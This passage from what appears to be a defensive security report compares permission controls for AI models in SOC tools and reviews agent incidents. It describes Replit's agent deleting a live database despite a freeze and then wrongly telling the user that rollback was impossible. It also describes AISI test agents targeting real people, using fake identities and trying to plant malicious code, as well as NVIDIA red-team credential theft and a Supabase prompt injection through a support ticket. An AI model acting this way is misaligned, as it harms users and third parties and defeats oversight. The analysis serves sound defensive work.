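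Google's example of a policy to prevent writing blocks every tool that lacks the read-only label, including any that Google forgets to label. It would still allow a tool that writes but is wrongly labelled read-only. The example applies to all users of a project, so it would also stop analysts' own assistants from adding case notes.

These controls have limits that matter to a SOC:

- **They don't examine arguments.** A policy can allow or refuse `execute_manual_action`, but it can't allow the action that blocks an address while refusing the one that isolates a machine. A SOC that wants only some response actions needs its own gateway, or narrower permissions in the connected products.
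- **They apply only to MCP tool calls.** The tools are wrappers around Google's ordinary programming interface. If the assistant's account is an administrator and its policy blocks `create_rule`, a thief with the account's credential could still create a rule through that interface. Removing the underlying permission closes both routes.
- **They are harder to see.** Google's web console doesn't support conditions on service or tool names, so administrators must manage them from the command line. A colleague who reviews permissions only in the console may miss them.
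- **They miss one server.** The conditions can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, which is part of Google Cloud's administration. A SOC assistant shouldn't connect to it anyway.

A customer can also restrict which services offer MCP tools. In February 2026, Google documented an organisation-wide policy that permitted only listed servers, using SecOps as the example. *Google Cloud remote MCP server for SecOps* (DanDye, 2026), a post by a Google employee, recommended this policy as a "global kill switch" for agents. The August page describes a deny policy that has a similar effect by exempting the permitted services. A SOC that relies on either policy should test it, because Google has changed other parts of the setup since the server's preview in January.

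An administrator selects which SecOps actions to enable for users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies. As in Security Copilot, this setting governs only one application, whereas the policies on tool calls apply to calls from any application.

### The products side by side

Splunk's server, whose query checks and role limits came up earlier, falls between the other two.

| Product and date of documentation | Reads | Changes | Role required | Can the customer disable one tool? | Default |
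|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, data exploration (June 2026) | Tables, free-form queries, entity verdicts, network graphs | Nothing | Security Reader; one more for entity verdicts | In the application that runs the assistant | Open to anyone with the role, once the company uses the data lake |
| Sentinel, triage (June 2026, preview) | Incidents, alerts, machines, users, free-form queries | Nothing | Depends on the caller's existing permissions | In the application | Follows those permissions |
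| Sentinel, custom tools (undated, preview) | Whatever the saved query returns | Nothing, if the query only reads | Security Reader or Global Reader to run; Security Operator or stronger to create | Yes, by deleting it or leaving it out | None until someone creates one |
| Google SecOps (August 2026) | Cases, alerts, logs, rules, feeds | Cases, rules, feeds, parsers; response actions through other products | Setup page lists administrator roles; custom roles optional | Yes, by policy for each account | Server on with the programming interface; callers need permission |
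| Splunk MCP server (2025–2026) | Free-form and saved searches | Safe-command list blocks risky search commands | Any role that has access to the tool | Yes, for each role | Safe-command list applies; administrators can extend it |

Microsoft's read-only lists are the safer starting point for a team that won't spend much time on configuration. The worst direct result of a hijacked Sentinel assistant is a wrong verdict or a leak of what it can read. Google's server can do more damage by default, but it gives a careful team finer control over tool names than Microsoft documents for Sentinel. It also suits a SOC that wants some response actions, which the Sentinel collections don't offer.

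### Acting as the analyst or as a separate account

All of these limits depend on the account used for each call. With delegated access, the analyst signs in and agrees to let the assistant act on her behalf, and the server gives it her permissions. With a separate identity, the assistant has its own account, and its permissions stay the same whoever is using it.

Microsoft and Google both let assistants use either a user's identity or a separate one. Microsoft's Sentinel connector can run on behalf of the signed-in user or under a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for a piece of software. Google accepts user credentials, service accounts and dedicated agent identities. In Gemini Enterprise, each user has to authorise access individually.

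Delegation, where the assistant acts with the user's own permissions, prevents users from getting data through the assistant that they aren't allowed to see. If a junior analyst can't read payroll logs, an assistant acting as her can't read them either. But if the assistant has its own account with access to payroll, she can ask it for the logs. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy for its own user, with no attacker involved. To prevent this when the assistant has a separate identity, the application has to check what each user is allowed to see before it answers.

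A senior analyst has the opposite problem, because all of her wider permissions pass to the assistant. Sentinel's current tools can't use most of these permissions because they are read-only, but Google's tools can. If an analyst has both administrator roles from Google's setup page and connects an assistant with her own login, any instruction planted in the logs could cause the assistant to misuse those permissions.

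Delegation also works badly at night. If an alert arrives at 3 a.m. while the analyst is asleep, the assistant must either wait or use an authorisation she gave earlier. Google's instructions for Gemini Enterprise include a request for offline access, which lets an application renew a user's authorisation while she is away. However, anyone who steals the stored authorisation could keep using her permissions until someone revokes it.

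A separate identity for the assistant keeps the logs clear, which was one of Thakker's reasons for it, and lets the team suspend the assistant without locking the analyst out during an attack. DanDye suggested using one's own login for initial tests and a service account for production. In March 2026, Google Cloud's *Use the Google SecOps MCP server* recommended a separate identity for agents so that customers could control and monitor their access. The newer setup page lists agent identities as one way to sign in but doesn't repeat the recommendation.

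The separate account still needs the right role. Microsoft's permissions guide advises customers to use roles with the fewest permissions, yet its table of recommended roles lists Microsoft Sentinel Contributor for software accounts, for "automated management tasks". That role can edit detection rules and manage incidents, which may suit a program that maintains the SIEM. An engineer who follows the recommendation for an assistant that only investigates would give it permissions that none of the Sentinel tools described above need.

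For a SOC that triages a shared queue, giving the assistant its own read-only account is the better default, with a check on what each analyst may ask it to reveal. Delegation, where the assistant acts with the analyst's permissions, makes more sense for a chat assistant that helps one analyst at a time, as long as a tool allowlist blocks the extra actions those permissions would allow.

### What customers grant in practice

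A documented default is weak evidence of common practice. Some customers will replace Google's administrator roles with custom ones before their first test, and others will leave them in place. Patel's account of pilots that kept their broad test permissions for six months suggests how customers come to leave the defaults in place, but not how many do.

Surveys could measure whether companies follow least privilege only if they asked about specific permissions. A security manager will probably say yes if asked whether her company follows the principle. A more useful survey would ask which roles the assistant's account has, whether it can disable a log source, and when someone last removed a permission from it. Collecting the role assignments themselves would be better still, since managers may not know about permissions that an engineer granted during setup.

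A SOC can compare the tools its assistant's account may call with the calls recorded over the past three months. In Google SecOps, audit logs make this comparison possible. If the assistant may call sixty tools and has used nine, the SOC would need a reason to keep each of the other fifty-one. Some may be worth keeping, because a tool for isolating machines could go unused until a serious attack.

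The results of successful calls also need checking against what analysts see. In March 2026, a customer replying to DanDye's post reported that event searches through Google's MCP server always returned nothing, although the same searches found events in the web interface. Nobody in the thread gave a cause, and one complaint doesn't show how common the fault was. But an assistant that receives an empty result may report that it found no further activity, so after narrowing its assistant's permissions, a team should run a few searches with known answers.

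## Incidents involving agents with shells, cloud administration or production databases

The sample allowlist leaves out the shell, cloud administration and the production database. Agents with access to each of these have caused damage or let testers break in, and the reports help readers judge whether removing the tool would have made a difference. None of these agents were used in a SOC, and most were used to write software.

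An accident is damage that an agent causes when nobody is attacking it, while a demonstrated attack is a failure that researchers cause deliberately to expose a weakness.

| Case | Kind | Access that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's tests of AI agents | Demonstrated attacks | Shell, stored credentials | Testers ran their own commands and took credentials |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Accident | Cloud administration | A cost-tracking service failed in one region |
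| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Accident | Production database | The agent deleted live data, which the user later recovered |
| Supabase's MCP server, July 2025 | Demonstrated attack | Production database | Private data reached a field the attacker could read, in a test setup |
| UK government tests, July 2026 | No attacker | Open internet | Agents targeted real people, with no known harm |

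### Shells and the secrets around them

NVIDIA's AI red team attacks systems, with their owners' permission, to find weaknesses. Over six months, it tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most took requests through a chat. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring problems in the agents the team could exploit: they answered people they shouldn't have, could run arbitrary code, could connect to any outside machine, and had plaintext passwords or tokens within reach.

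Sometimes the testers got what they wanted just by asking. They often told an agent that they were debugging it or were administrators, and the agent regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker a command line on the agent's machine.

Developers had tried to prevent this with warnings in the system prompt, a second model that judged each command, or an allowlist of commands. The red team found that all of these gave limited protection. Command allowlists work differently from tool allowlists, so this finding does not by itself undermine the case for tool allowlists. A coding agent needs commands such as `npm install`, which downloads a software package and can run code inside it. An attacker who controls the package can therefore run code through an allowed command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance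 for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control what the resulting program does.

A SOC would have the same problem if it gave its assistant a shell limited to commands for reading logs. `grep` only searches text, but `find` and `awk` can start other programs, so either could let an attacker run commands that aren't on the list. A tool allowlist without a shell avoids this problem as long as none of the allowed tools can run programs.

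The red team recommends avoiding command-line tools wherever possible. Where an agent needs one, the team would combine a short list of allowed commands with limits that the operating system enforces, such as blocking outside connections by default and preventing the agent from writing files outside its work folder. The limit on writing matters even if the agent has no shell, because some files run automatically when a person opens a terminal, and an agent that can edit them can get its code run later.

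The testers found credentials in environment variables, command histories and configuration files. Blocking outside connections slowed them down because they had to work through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly, but they could often still get the credentials by leading the agent step by step until it printed them in the chat. A SOC assistant could leak a password in a case note the same way. Removing the shell takes away the easiest way to read these secrets, but the application should also keep them out of the model's input and any files its tools can read.

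Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. A tool allowlist doesn't control who may send the assistant requests, so a SOC that puts its assistant in a company-wide chat channel needs a separate rule specifying who may use it.

### Cloud administration and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the outage, but Amazon disputes this.

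The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one of them said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which took the service down for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

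Amazon attributes the outage to misconfigured access controls and says the same mistake could have caused it with any developer tool or without one. It says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS considered the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said Kiro requests authorisation by default.

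Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because AWS never published its internal report. In its reply, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro deleted the environment. But in both accounts, someone had more access than intended. Amazon's version supports restricting access at least as strongly as the newspaper's, because if a badly configured role can cause an outage with any tool, fixing the role protects against outages from all tools.

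If the newspaper is right about the deletion, "coincidence" is harder to accept, because the agent selected deleting the environment from the actions its role allowed. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a smaller repair.

A role that could change the faulty component but not delete the environment would have prevented the reported outcome. Amazon's added safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which, unlike removing the permission, depends on the reviewer noticing the problem.

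Taking cloud administration away from Kiro would also have prevented the deletion, but Kiro might then have been unable to make the repair. Removing it from a SOC assistant that investigates alerts would limit the assistant's work much less. If the server that collects sign-in logs stopped responding, an assistant with cloud administration might delete and recreate the server, losing any logs that hadn't yet been forwarded. Without that tool, the assistant could only report that the logs had stopped arriving, which is all its job requires.

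### A deleted production database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted the project's live database despite a "code and action freeze" meant to stop any changes to live systems, Fortune (2025) reported. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's social media posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible".

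Accounts differ on whether the loss was permanent. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with AI-generated text, describes permanent data loss. Fortune interviewed Lemkin and reported that he recovered the data himself. Fortune is probably the better source on this point.

The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. It also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not it is the real one. A SOC investigating its own assistant's mistake should therefore rely on the record of tool calls and ask an engineer what can be restored.

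The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had a working connection to the live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. If the agent had held a credential only for the development database, the same commands could have deleted only test data. Replit also announced improvements to its rollback system and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

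SOCs also have freezes. After a break-in, the team may tell everyone to leave an affected server alone so that investigators can examine it. An assistant with no tool for changing the server can't break that rule, even if nobody tells it about the freeze.

### A planted support ticket at Supabase

The company Supabase hosts databases and publishes an MCP server that lets AI assistants query them. In July 2025, a team called General Analysis showed how an outsider could use this server to steal data. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, which customers write. One ticket contains instructions for the assistant.

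The assistant connects to the database through an account called service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the rules Supabase customers can set to control which records each user may see. The planted ticket gets the assistant to read private data and copy it into a text field that the attacker can see. One MCP server therefore supplies all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

Supabase disputed parts of this in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company said it knew of no reported leak from a customer's database through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. These statements are compatible with Willison's account. The row-level security rules still applied to ordinary users, but the assistant's account was exempt.

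Several restrictions could have changed the outcome:

- **A narrower credential.** If the account could read only the support tickets, the assistant couldn't have reached the rest of the database. It might still have leaked other customers' tickets.
- **Read-only access.** This would have stopped the assistant from copying data into the attacker's field. It wouldn't have stopped a leak through another tool, such as email.
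- **Approval for each call.** The developer might have noticed the suspicious query. Supabase recommends this setting but warns that people get tired of approving calls and that part of a query may be off screen.

Supabase had already tried putting warnings around query results so that models wouldn't follow instructions in the data, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It mainly recommends connecting agents to development copies or anonymised data instead of production data.

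A SOC can't follow this advice for its logs, because an assistant needs real data to investigate a sign-in. The SOC can still follow it for the customer database and have an analyst look up the occasional record that a case depends on.

Supabase has since started offering a hosted MCP server. On its setup page, Supabase advises users to limit the server to one project and warns that it can otherwise access all of their projects. A user who skips this step therefore gives the assistant more access, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

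### Agents that used open internet access beyond their task

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026, it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute gave them access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the model developers' filters for cyber misuse.

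AISI's *Incident Report* says that some of the agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

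The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The institute attributes the agents' behaviour partly to persistence on a difficult task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or planted instructions for them to find. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also went too far in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to limit their internet use, because such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary.

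The agents used a connection that the institute had given them for a legitimate purpose, and didn't break out of their isolated test machines. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, because the malicious code was aimed at a project on GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools an agent might download. The institute would have had to allow downloads while blocking sign-ups and posts, or provide a local copy of approved tools.

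AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. The institute is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

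A SOC assistant works under different conditions, since it normally runs with the developer's filters on and its task is to explain an alert, not to break into a network. But it may also face a problem it can't solve with its approved tools, such as a file in an unfamiliar encoding. If it has a shell and open internet access, it may try things its team never considered. The safer response is to tell an analyst which tool is missing.

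### What case reports cannot show

Case reports can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how often it happens. The Replit case is one deletion, and nobody has counted the agents that had access to production databases that month and deleted nothing. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents its red team tested or how many it broke into.

The UK tests are the exception, because the institute published the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. That percentage is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

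Reports also leave out most cases where a restriction worked. If Kiro's role had lacked permission to delete the environment, its request would have failed with an error message, and newspapers would not have reported it. Also missing are cases where broad access helped, such as an agent using a shell to fix a server overnight. Collecting more incidents of the same kind would not show whether restriction does more good than harm, because they would include neither the failures that restriction prevented nor the useful work it blocked.

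Claims about what would have changed the outcome are also made with hindsight. After an agent has deleted a database, it is easy to name the permission that allowed it, but the engineer who set up the agent had to choose among dozens of permissions without knowing which would matter.

Accounts of these incidents often come from interested parties. Amazon was defending its product, Supabase was answering criticism of its own server, and NVIDIA includes its own sandbox among the ones it recommends. Published cases probably also overrepresent damage that users notice, such as deletions and outages, because a leak of a few records or a misjudged alert may go unnoticed.

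The five cases are more useful for understanding powerful tools than for understanding SOC assistants. Coding agents often need to run programs and change systems, while an assistant that triages alerts mostly reads data. Dangerous tools are therefore easier to remove from a SOC assistant, but the remaining risks are different. For example, none of the five cases shows an attacker getting an alert closed.

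The examples from SOCs are mostly demonstrations, such as LevelBlue's altered log summaries and Tenet's DNS change. Patel describes an accident in real use, in which an AI analyst searched payroll data, but the account cannot be verified. None of these is a documented compromise of a deployed SOC assistant. Such a compromise might have happened without becoming public, since the company would have little reason to publicise it.

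A SOC can collect some of the missing evidence from its own assistant. The gateway's log shows how many calls it refused, and analysts can review a sample to estimate how many would have caused harm and how many would have helped an investigation. The team also needs to count the cases that the assistant couldn't finish for lack of a tool, because a model rarely tries to call a tool that it hasn't been shown.
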